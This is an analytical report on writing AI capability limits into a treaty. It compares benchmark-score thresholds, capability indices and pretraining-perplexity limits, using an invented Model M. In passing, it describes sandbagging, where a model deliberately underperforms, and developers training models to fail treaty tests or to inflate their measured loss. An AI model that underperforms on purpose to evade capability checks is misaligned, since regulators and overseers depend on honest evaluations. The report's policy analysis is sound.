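# Test scores or underlying abilities: two ways to define AI capability limits in a treaty

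## Two ways to write a capability limit into a treaty

A capability limit is a rule that restricts artificial intelligence (AI) according to what it can do. In a treaty, each state would promise not to build AI models beyond some level of ability, and not to let companies on its territory build them. That level is the capability threshold, the point at which a treaty obligation or prohibition begins to apply to a model. A developer whose model is above the threshold may have to give other states a report and access for inspectors, or may have to stop developing it.

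A model is a trained AI system made up of numbers that an automated training process sets. Engineers don't write its abilities in by hand, so developers learn what a new model can do mostly by giving it tasks. This makes a capability threshold harder to draft than many older treaty limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships by displacement, which anyone can calculate from the right measurements. A model's ability can't be measured that directly, so a treaty has to specify what counts as showing it.

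A test-based definition sets the threshold as a score on a named evaluation, and the score alone determines whether a model has crossed it. An ability-based definition sets the threshold as something a model can do, and states may use any relevant evidence to show that a model can do it. Both definitions may aim at the same danger, but they allow different evidence when two states disagree about a particular model.

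### Who applies the threshold, and what follows

Published drafts show roughly what the rest of a treaty would look like under either kind of definition. The fullest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants states to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task.

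Companies build most advanced models, but a treaty binds governments, so each government has to impose the limit on its own developers and is responsible for their compliance. The draft also expects governments to monitor one another using satellites and intelligence services, and it offers protection and asylum to whistleblowers.

The inspectorate in Scher and colleagues' draft, called the Coalition Technical Body, would monitor the larger training runs, test models at its own or other monitored sites, and order a pause if monitoring turned up "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The draft does not list which capabilities would be worrisome. The stated purpose of the model tests is to show whether the treaty's other limits need revising, not whether anyone has violated the treaty.

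A political council then decides whether a state has broken the treaty, though the technical body can compile documents and recommend measures. A treaty could instead have a panel of technical experts determine whether a model crossed the threshold, leaving the council to decide only how to respond. This division matters more under an ability-based definition, where somebody has to weigh several kinds of evidence, than under a test-based one, where the panel might have little to do beyond confirming a score.

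This draft's procedure for disputes borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention and sets short deadlines. A state that suspects another of a violation notifies it, and the accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the accuser is not satisfied with the explanation, it may ask the council for help or request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the council calls for an inspection, the host state has 24 hours to open the site.

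The treaty drafts differ widely on who would interpret a phrase that calls for judgment. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives this job to a council that acts by consensus. Its first members are two rivals, the United States and China. The draft makes no exception for an accused member, so on a plain reading neither country could face an adverse finding, or even a challenge inspection, without its own agreement. A related draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gives the same powers to a council of fifteen states that decides by majority. An earlier draft, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), has no council. It leaves disputes to negotiation between the states concerned and the creation of an enforcement agency to later talks.

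If the council finds a violation, it could impose extra monitoring, make the offending state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, it could recommend what Scher and colleagues call Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on the facilities involved. The draft also lets states take these actions before the council makes a finding, if there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence, and the council reviews each action. Because the consequences are so serious, both the accused government and its accuser would dispute the exact wording of the definition.

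### Where matters stand in late 2026

No treaty that caps AI capability is in force. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington on 25 September 2026 to continue a dialogue on AI and to discuss a mechanism for notifying incidents, but they concluded no binding agreement (Mills 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord calls for internal controls on frontier models, including monitoring of what they can do, as well as an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight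 by a board committee. None of these measures sets a level of capability that a model may not exceed. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of proposals since 2023 by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), found that most proposals for actual treaties define their limits by training computation, the amount of arithmetic used to make a model.

Some of the people who drafted those computation limits would have preferred capability limits. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* states, "Ideally, we would place thresholds directly on AI capabilities". But a developer learns a model's capabilities only after training it, and by then, in MIRI's view, a dangerous model may be impossible to contain. This objection applies equally to test-based and ability-based definitions, since both need a model to examine. It is a reason to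 set some other limit earlier in the process, but it doesn't help a drafter who also wants a capability limit choose between a test score and a described ability.

The drafts do use ability wording, usually to define what the treaty is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could confirm that ability by having a system demonstrate it, so the draft assumes that anyone who trains a model in breach of its limits and without authorization is aiming at superintelligence. Miotti proposed a lower limit, an outright ban on human-level AI, defined by "human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks". The campaign group PauseAI's threshold included models with capabilities "expected to exceed GPT-4", which OpenAI released in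 2023. Scholefield and colleagues record that PauseAI itself thought this hard to predict and perhaps hard to enforce.

National bills have adopted similar language. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes proposals in the United States and Britain. The American bill by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would cover a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities matching or exceeding those of humans across a broad range of tasks. The added words about modification would let a regulator consider what somebody could readily make a system do, as well as what it does today, although the meaning of "easily" is open to dispute. The bill would be domestic law, but it would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

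None of these definitions specifies what evidence would show that a model meets it, and none names a test and a forbidden score. Miotti comes closest, with a clause that lets individual states base their own stricter rules on "benchmark performance", meaning results on standard tests for AI models. Scholefield and colleagues note that in some other proposals, test results decide whether a developer may continue with a model. Someone would still have to specify which test and which result.

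### Articles A and B, and the case of Model M

An invented example about models that can do AI research will make the two forms easier to compare. This ability particularly worries treaty drafters because a model with it could help produce more capable successors, perhaps within months. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research.

An evaluation suite is a fixed set of tasks with rules for running and scoring them. The example uses an invented suite, Suite S, which has 200 tasks meant to measure skill at AI research. A model's score is the share of tasks it solves. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. A tester who puts little effort into elicitation may record a low score for a strong model.

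Scholefield and colleagues point out that changes to the prompts alone can shift results significantly. Scher and colleagues would have their inspectorate keep track of elicitation because someone might find a new way of prompting that makes an old model do much better on a critical test, without any change to the model's weights.

Suppose, then, that a treaty contains one of the following two articles.

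> **Article A.** No Party shall develop or deploy, or permit anyone within its jurisdiction to develop or deploy, any model that scores 50% or more on Suite S.

> **Article B.** No Party shall develop or deploy, or permit anyone within its jurisdiction to develop or deploy, any model able to carry out AI research projects without human direction, as established by any relevant evidence.

Article A is a test-based definition. Its text does not mention research, and only the choice of the 200 tasks connects it to research. Those tasks would probably be listed in an annex that few ministers read. Article B is an ability-based definition and contains no number. It describes the feared ability directly, but it does not specify how long or difficult a project has to be, or how little help from people counts as none.

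A company in one member state has trained Model M. In the first run of Suite S, M solves 92 of the 200 tasks, a score of 46%. It would have needed to solve eight more tasks to reach the threshold in Article A.

Another member state then produces logs (step-by-step records of a model's activity) that show M completing a long AI research project. During the project, M had access to costly tools of a kind that the first run of Suite S did not provide.

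Finally, a second laboratory runs Suite S on M again, puts more work into elicitation, and reports a higher score, this one above 50%.

Nobody disputes these events. M's home state relies on the 46% score, while the other state relies on the logs and the second laboratory's result and asks the expert body to find that M is over the limit. Under Article A, the expert body's first difficulty is that it has two scores for one model, and the article does not specify whose run counts or how hard a tester may try to get a high score.

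## A limit written as a test score

Both scores for Model M may be genuine, because any score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. Article A sets none of those conditions, so each state will favour the ones that suit its case.

Under Article A, M's developer and home state want a low score, whereas most people who publish AI test results, such as a company launching a product, want a high one. The usual precautions against inflated scores therefore won't be enough.

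### The conditions of the test

A treaty has to name a version of Suite S, because the makers of test suites correct faulty tasks and replace easy ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released a second version of its mathematics suite FrontierMath in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Suppose the makers of Suite S withdrew 16 tasks as faulty and M had failed all of them. M would then have solved 92 tasks out of 184, exactly 50%, and would be over the limit without having changed at all. If Article A gave no version, the two states would argue about which edition the treaty meant. (A procedure for updating the suite is a separate matter.)

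Drafters also have to decide who may see the tasks. Leaked answers can raise a score, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among the large AI developers, recommends checking a model's training data for test material. The report also mentions "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms. Article A gives a developer a reason to encourage this. If the 200 tasks were public, the developer could train M to fail a dozen of them, which would lower the score by six points without reducing M's research skill. Secret tasks make this harder, but M's home state would then have to accept a finding based on tasks it had never seen. Without a rule on access, either state could respond to an unwelcome score by alleging a leak, and the expert body would have to find out who had seen the tasks.

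A model's test score can depend on how evaluators treat refusals. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has safeguards that block some requests. As *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains, evaluators could count a refusal as a failure or send the prompt to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded Fable 5 falling back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. On Suite S, 8% would be 16 tasks, twice the gap between M and the limit.

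Counting refusals as failures would also let a developer lower M's score by training it to turn down research tasks. The Frontier Model Forum describes a remedy that some developers already use when testing for dangerous abilities. Because outsiders can often get round a model's safety restrictions, these developers keep a version with fewer restrictions solely for testing. Drafters who wanted the treaty's test to use such a version would have to require it in the text, since "any model" in Article A could mean either version.

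A model may complete a task without earning full marks. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, scores a model on whether it finishes and on how few actions it needs compared with people.

The same benchmark provides the clearest evidence about tools. A harness is the software around a model that passes it each task and controls what it can use and remember. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, the company found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves as the record grew. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when its researchers kept the reasoning and summarized long records instead of cutting them. OpenAI argued that testers should use these settings because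 its customers do.

ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, reasonably answers that its standard harness makes comparison fair by giving every company's model the same minimal interface, and that a truly general AI should cope with that. It now reports results both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these figures for a newer OpenAI model, with the cost of each run. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts. The Provider Adapter is a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features.

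| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

If a treaty had set a limit of 50% on this benchmark, Astra would have far exceeded it at every effort setting with the adapter. With the standard harness, whether it exceeded the limit would have depended on the effort setting. OpenAI would then presumably have argued for the standard harness, the reverse of its position in July. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, but again only with the adapter.

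People also lose track of these conditions when they repeat a score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The higher score came from the adapter and the lower one from the standard harness. TNW itself had printed the comparison.

Computation per task needs its own rule, but capping the cost of a run might exclude the best results. In the standard-harness column, the maximum setting has the highest score and the lowest cost, so a $30,000 cap would have excluded every setting except the one that did best. It would be safer to name the setting itself, or to require enough computation that adding more would hardly change the score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as thinking time grows. Requiring that much computation would bring the test closer to M's best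 performance, which is what the other states are worried about.

### Attempts, and who runs the test

In test reports, a task sometimes counts as solved if the model succeeds on any of several tries. For example, Willison quotes a score of 99.2% "within four attempts" for GPT-6 Astra on a test of reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled form).

Allowing M two attempts at each task could raise its score a great deal. If M had a 46% chance of success on each attempt, and failing once didn't change its chance on the next, it would fail both attempts on about 29% of tasks (0.54 × 0.54) and score about 71%.

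The real gain would be smaller because tasks differ in difficulty. M will solve some of them every time and others never, and a second attempt helps with neither. Suppose M always solves 72 tasks, never solves 88, and has an even chance on each of the other 40. With one attempt per task, it still averages 92 successes, or 46%. With two, it solves an average of three quarters of the 40 uncertain tasks instead of half, for a total of 102, or 51%. If M also tends to repeat its mistakes, the gain shrinks further. But even a five-point gain would put M over the limit, so the treaty must specify the number of attempts to settle whether M is legal.

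Repeating the whole suite raises a similar problem. With the same mix of tasks, a single run would reach 100 successes by luck slightly less than 1% of the time. A hostile laboratory that ran Suite S a hundred times and published only its best result would have better than even odds of reporting 50% or more. The developer could publish only M's worst run, and neither would need to falsify any results.

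So the article has to specify whose test run counts. The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers implement and score the same benchmarks inconsistently, which makes two laboratories' results hard to compare even when both act in good faith. The treaty's inspectorate would probably be the best choice, but it would need access to M, and M's home state might resist. If Article A accepted runs from any competent laboratory, it would need a rule for combining results. Without one, the expert body would have to choose between 46% and the higher score by judging the laboratories, which is the kind of decision a test-based definition was supposed to avoid.

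### A score near the limit

Even a perfectly run test leaves some doubt about a score of 46%. If the 200 tasks are a sample of the research work that the states care about, another 200 of the same kind would give a somewhat different result. The usual approximation for the 95% interval, a range that should contain the model's true success rate for 95 samples in every hundred, is:

0.46 ± 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 200) = 0.46 ± 0.07

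This puts M's true rate between about 39% and 53%, a range that includes the limit. Article A needs a rule for such cases, and there are three obvious ones. If the rule uses the score itself (the point estimate), a model is over the limit at 100 solved tasks. If the bottom of the interval has to pass 50%, a model is over the limit at 114. If only the top has to pass 50%, it is over at 87. M solved 92, so it breaks the treaty only under the third rule.

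Whether to act at 87 tasks or require 114 depends on which mistake the states fear more. The higher bar protects a developer from a false accusation, while the lower one protects everyone else from a dangerous model that scored low by chance. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may err towards flagging too many models for further assessment, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra test. That is a good argument for a low bar when the consequence is more testing, but a much weaker one when the consequence could be sanctions or a military strike.

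A longer test would reduce the doubt, but it would have to be much longer. Suppose the states want at most a 5% chance of clearing a model whose true rate is 50%, and an 80% chance of clearing one whose true rate is 46%. The number of tasks they need is roughly:

(1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.04² ≈ 970

Here 1.645 and 0.84 are the standard values for those two error rates, 0.25 reflects the variation in a pass-or-fail result near 50%, and 0.04 is the gap between the two rates. Suites of this length are hard to build when each task is a substantial piece of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite of 206 professional tasks that took 14 specialist partners to build. Halving the gap quadruples the number of tasks needed, so telling 48% from 50% would take nearly 3,900, and however long the suite is, some model will score too close to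 the limit to classify reliably.

Article A can also be read as limiting only the score on the 200 tasks in Suite S, which makes the problem smaller. Nobody then has to estimate how M would do on other tasks, and the only uncertainty is chance variation between runs. If M has 72 sure successes and 40 even chances, nearly all runs will fall between 43% and 49%, and averaging several will narrow the range with little extra work. This reading fits a test-based definition better, but it also means that the states no longer ask whether a score of 50% on these tasks indicates much about AI research, which matters a good deal in practice.

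### Would an index serve better than one suite?

A single benchmark suite measures a narrow range of work, and strong models eventually score near its maximum. Some analysts therefore combine many benchmarks into one number. The best-known example is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses a form of item response theory. Exam boards use this theory to compare candidates who took different exams, by estimating each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together.

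For AI, each model takes the place of a candidate and each benchmark the place of a question. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, give every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which reflects how quickly scores rise as models improve. In its simplest form, the expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model's expected score rises with its capability along an S-shaped curve. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 160 should score 50%, one at 150 about 12%, and one at 170 about 88%. Models at 210 and 220 would both score almost 100%, so only a harder benchmark could separate them. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be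 compared if other models' scores link their tests. Ho and colleagues joined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models in this way.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra soon scored about the same. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither model met Epoch's standard for an employee.

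Epoch also publishes 90% intervals for most models, and they show how hard it would be to place a limit. These are from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

A treaty limit of 162 would have forbidden Fable 5 and allowed the other three models, though all four uncertainty intervals include 162. Each interval is about six points wide. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so six points is around five months of progress at the frontier.

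A bigger difficulty for a treaty is that a model's index score can change without anyone retesting the model. Epoch fits all the numbers jointly, so adding a model or benchmark may slightly shift the scores of models whose own results haven't changed. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists the model's score as 166, and by November it was 169. New test results may explain some or all of that rise, but a government facing sanctions would want to know exactly how much of it they explain. Epoch also changes its method. Early in 2026, according to the news site Aigazine, it began using each model's best result across all settings instead of scoring the settings separately.

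States could deal with this by freezing the index. The treaty would list the benchmarks with their difficulties and slopes, and the inspectorate would calculate M's capability from M's results alone. But every benchmark would need its own rules on tools, attempts and the other conditions, and the frozen list would become outdated, as any suite does.

The choice of benchmarks would still be contentious, because it can decide which model ranks higher. Lee puts GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Astra five points behind on the rival Intelligence Index, though it allowed Fable to fall back on another model when it refused. The two indices use different scales, so only the rankings can be compared, not the sizes of the gaps. Within the ECI, Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, below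 Fable 5.1's 167. American and Chinese negotiators would soon work out which mix of benchmarks favoured their own companies.

An index would serve a treaty better than a single suite if the states wanted to limit general capability. A developer would find it harder to lower dozens of results than one, and the inspectorate could add harder benchmarks without inventing a new scale. Article A has a narrower target, for which an index seems worse. Epoch AI cautions that highly specialized models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. A model trained only to do AI research, which is what the drafters fear, might score below an index limit that a more general but less dangerous model exceeded. Epoch also requires results on at least four benchmarks before it gives a model a general score, so a treaty would have to make testing compulsory to prevent developers from avoiding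 the limit by keeping their models away from testers.

### Article A with its conditions filled in

A usable version of Article A might look like this:

> **Article A (completed).** No Party shall develop or deploy any model that scores 50% or more on Suite S, version 1.0, or permit anyone within its jurisdiction to do so. The inspectorate shall test a version of the model without safety refusals, on tasks it keeps secret. The model shall have one attempt at each task, with the tools and computation in Annex 1. Annex 2 contains the scoring rules. The score is the average of five runs, and the inspectorate shall make no allowance for error.

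Under this text, the expert body would no longer have to choose between the home state's 46% and the other laboratory's higher score. Either score, or the logs of M's long project, could be a reason to ask for an official test, but none of them would count towards the result. The expert body would confirm that the inspectorate had followed the rules and report one number.

Developers would know in advance what the treaty forbids. They couldn't see the secret tasks, but they could use published samples and the annexes to estimate a model's score during development and stop before it reached 50%. Article B gives developers no comparable warning, because they can't be sure how a future panel will interpret their logs.

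Decisions could also be quick, which matters in a treaty with deadlines as short as those Scher and colleagues propose. Even five runs of the tests would cost little compared with a dispute between governments. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* puts the cost of running the nine evaluations in its index at $3,013, though long research projects would cost more, as the ARC-AGI-3 runs did.

The same rules and the same 200 tasks would apply to every country's models, whether the developer was American or from a small state. A standard setup may still suit one company's models better than another's, as OpenAI's complaint about the ARC-AGI-3 harness shows. But a state could raise that objection during negotiations over the annex, and it would have less excuse for raising it after its own model had failed.

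A limit written as a test score would leave little room for political judgement once the treaty was in force. To spare an ally, the council would have to reject a score that its own inspectorate had produced under rules the council's members had signed. Governments would do most of their political bargaining earlier, over which tasks and tools to list in the annexes. They would not yet know which model would be the first to score 49%, though the country with the strongest models would have a fair idea.

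## Prediction error as a proposed common limit

A test-based definition could measure how well a model predicts text instead of how well it performs a set of tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies agree on limits based partly on this measure. The proposal addressed companies rather than governments, but a treaty could use the same measure.

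Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, connects the essay with two recent events. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October, probably in large part because Anthropic was using AI to do the research. METR thought the true pace could be anywhere from 30% faster to three times as fast. Then a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Many researchers took both events as signs that AI might soon build its own successors, the danger that Articles A and B are meant to address.

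### How to measure prediction error

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the second, reinforcement learning, it attempts problems and receives rewards for its successes. Pretraining loss is the model's average error, at the end of the first stage, in predicting text.

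To calculate it, a tester gives the model a text and looks up the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The tester then takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token, and a model gives "really" a probability of 20%, "like" 50% and "chocolate" 20%. Its loss is:

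(−ln 0.20 − ln 0.50 − ln 0.20) / 3 = (1.61 + 0.69 + 1.61) / 3 ≈ 1.30

A better model might give the same words 40%, 80% and 25%, for a loss of about 0.84. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity is about 2.3, roughly equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. Because a lower loss is better, a model would break a limit on loss by falling below it.

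The test text has to be new to the model, which might otherwise have memorized it. OpenAI uses its own internal code, which it keeps out of training. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes its developers joking that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for a company's code). According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked perplexity since at least 2019 and has used internal code as the test text since GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

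### The published values and the missing limit

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports the main losses that Pachocki published. The table adds the corresponding perplexities and the range in which Pachocki expects new capabilities.

| Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | A model that produced major results in mathematics |
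| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Further "transformative capabilities" |

The last row is a vague forecast. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes Pachocki as saying that he doesn't know what these capabilities will be and that "we may not be testing for them today".

Models could reach that range soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the faster rate and nearly three years at the slower one. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*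 (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of unseen text.

In his essay, Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which companies would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. He expects surprises at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, so a cautious drafter would set the limit at a higher loss.

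A prediction score would therefore determine when companies stop, but it can't determine when they resume. Someone would have to judge whether a new monitoring method worked well enough to count as the milestone for resuming. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, doubts that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a broader appeal for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They backed perplexity as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Like Pachocki, they did not say what the first limit should be. They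 also did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Why some researchers favour it

A loss figure avoids most of the arguments about test conditions that made the completed Article A so long. Predicting text involves no tools, no repeated attempts and no refusals. OpenAI also states that step-by-step reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If two laboratories ran the same pretrained model on the same text, they should get almost the same number, which would leave little room for a dispute like the one over Model M's two scores.

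A limit on loss would also partly address MIRI's objection that developers learn a model's capabilities only after training it, because they can measure loss during pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has doubts about loss as a limit, but in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he calls it "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. An inspectorate with access to a training run could stop the run before the developer had a finished model to contain.

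Pachocki's main argument is that benchmarks become outdated within months of release, while perplexity has remained a reliable measure of raw capability. Perplexity might also register progress towards an ability that nobody has written a test for, though it wouldn't show which one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

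Some supporters compare the measure with limits on training computation. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently. Anthropic's figures support this. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would not have covered those models.

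### Kaplan's counterexamples

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December. He first objected that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, and he used OpenAI's own models to show how large those gains can be. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these models' losses beside their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. Two of them, o1 and o3, are reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

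| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points lower than o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

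Anthropic adapted its index from Epoch AI's public one and added many internal benchmarks, so scores on the two are not directly comparable. Both indexes rank the reasoning models in the same order, and on Epoch AI's, o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1.

This is a serious problem for a treaty aimed at AI research. If M gained most of its research skill through reinforcement learning, it could have the same loss as an earlier model that was useless for research, and the expert body would have to treat the two alike.

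But Kaplan's examples all date from 2024 and early 2025, when pretraining was contributing unusually little. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from training after pretraining. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3. A limit on loss would probably restrain developers today more than it would have in 2024, at least until they put more effort into the stages after pretraining.

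### Ways round a loss limit

Kaplan expects companies to do that, and thinks the result could be more dangerous than what the limit prevented. He thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to make a model behave in ways people did not intend. Anthropic's models practise tasks in thousands of environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

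Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He studied open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, capping perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially once a cap leaves only two ways to improve, later training and extra computation at the time of use.

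Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Stein-Perlman raises the same worry about any limit on finished models. Research would continue to accumulate while the limit was in place, and a country that stole the results could suddenly end the slowdown.

A developer could also manipulate the loss figure. Kaplan argues that changes to training or to the format of the test could make a model's loss look worse while barely reducing its abilities. This is easy because the loss is logarithmic, so it rises sharply when a model gives the right token a low probability. Suppose a developer trains a model on formatting slightly different from that of the test text, so that on one token in twenty it gives the right answer a probability of 10% instead of 90%. The average loss rises by (ln 9)/20, or about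 0.11. That is more than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though the model may be just as good at writing code.

Manheim nevertheless thinks pretraining perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible measures. He accepts that a developer could easily sabotage it on a given text. A treaty would therefore have to keep the text secret, as the completed Article A does with its tasks.

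### Losses from different companies

Pachocki wants a measure that can be compared across developers, but each company measures loss on its own private code. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve but cautioned that only its slope, not its level, can be compared with OpenAI's. If both companies reported a loss of 0.80, nobody could tell from those figures which model was better.

A shared text would solve only part of the problem, because companies also use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Manheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This spreads the error over more tokens and lowers the average error per token, so a naive comparison makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are.

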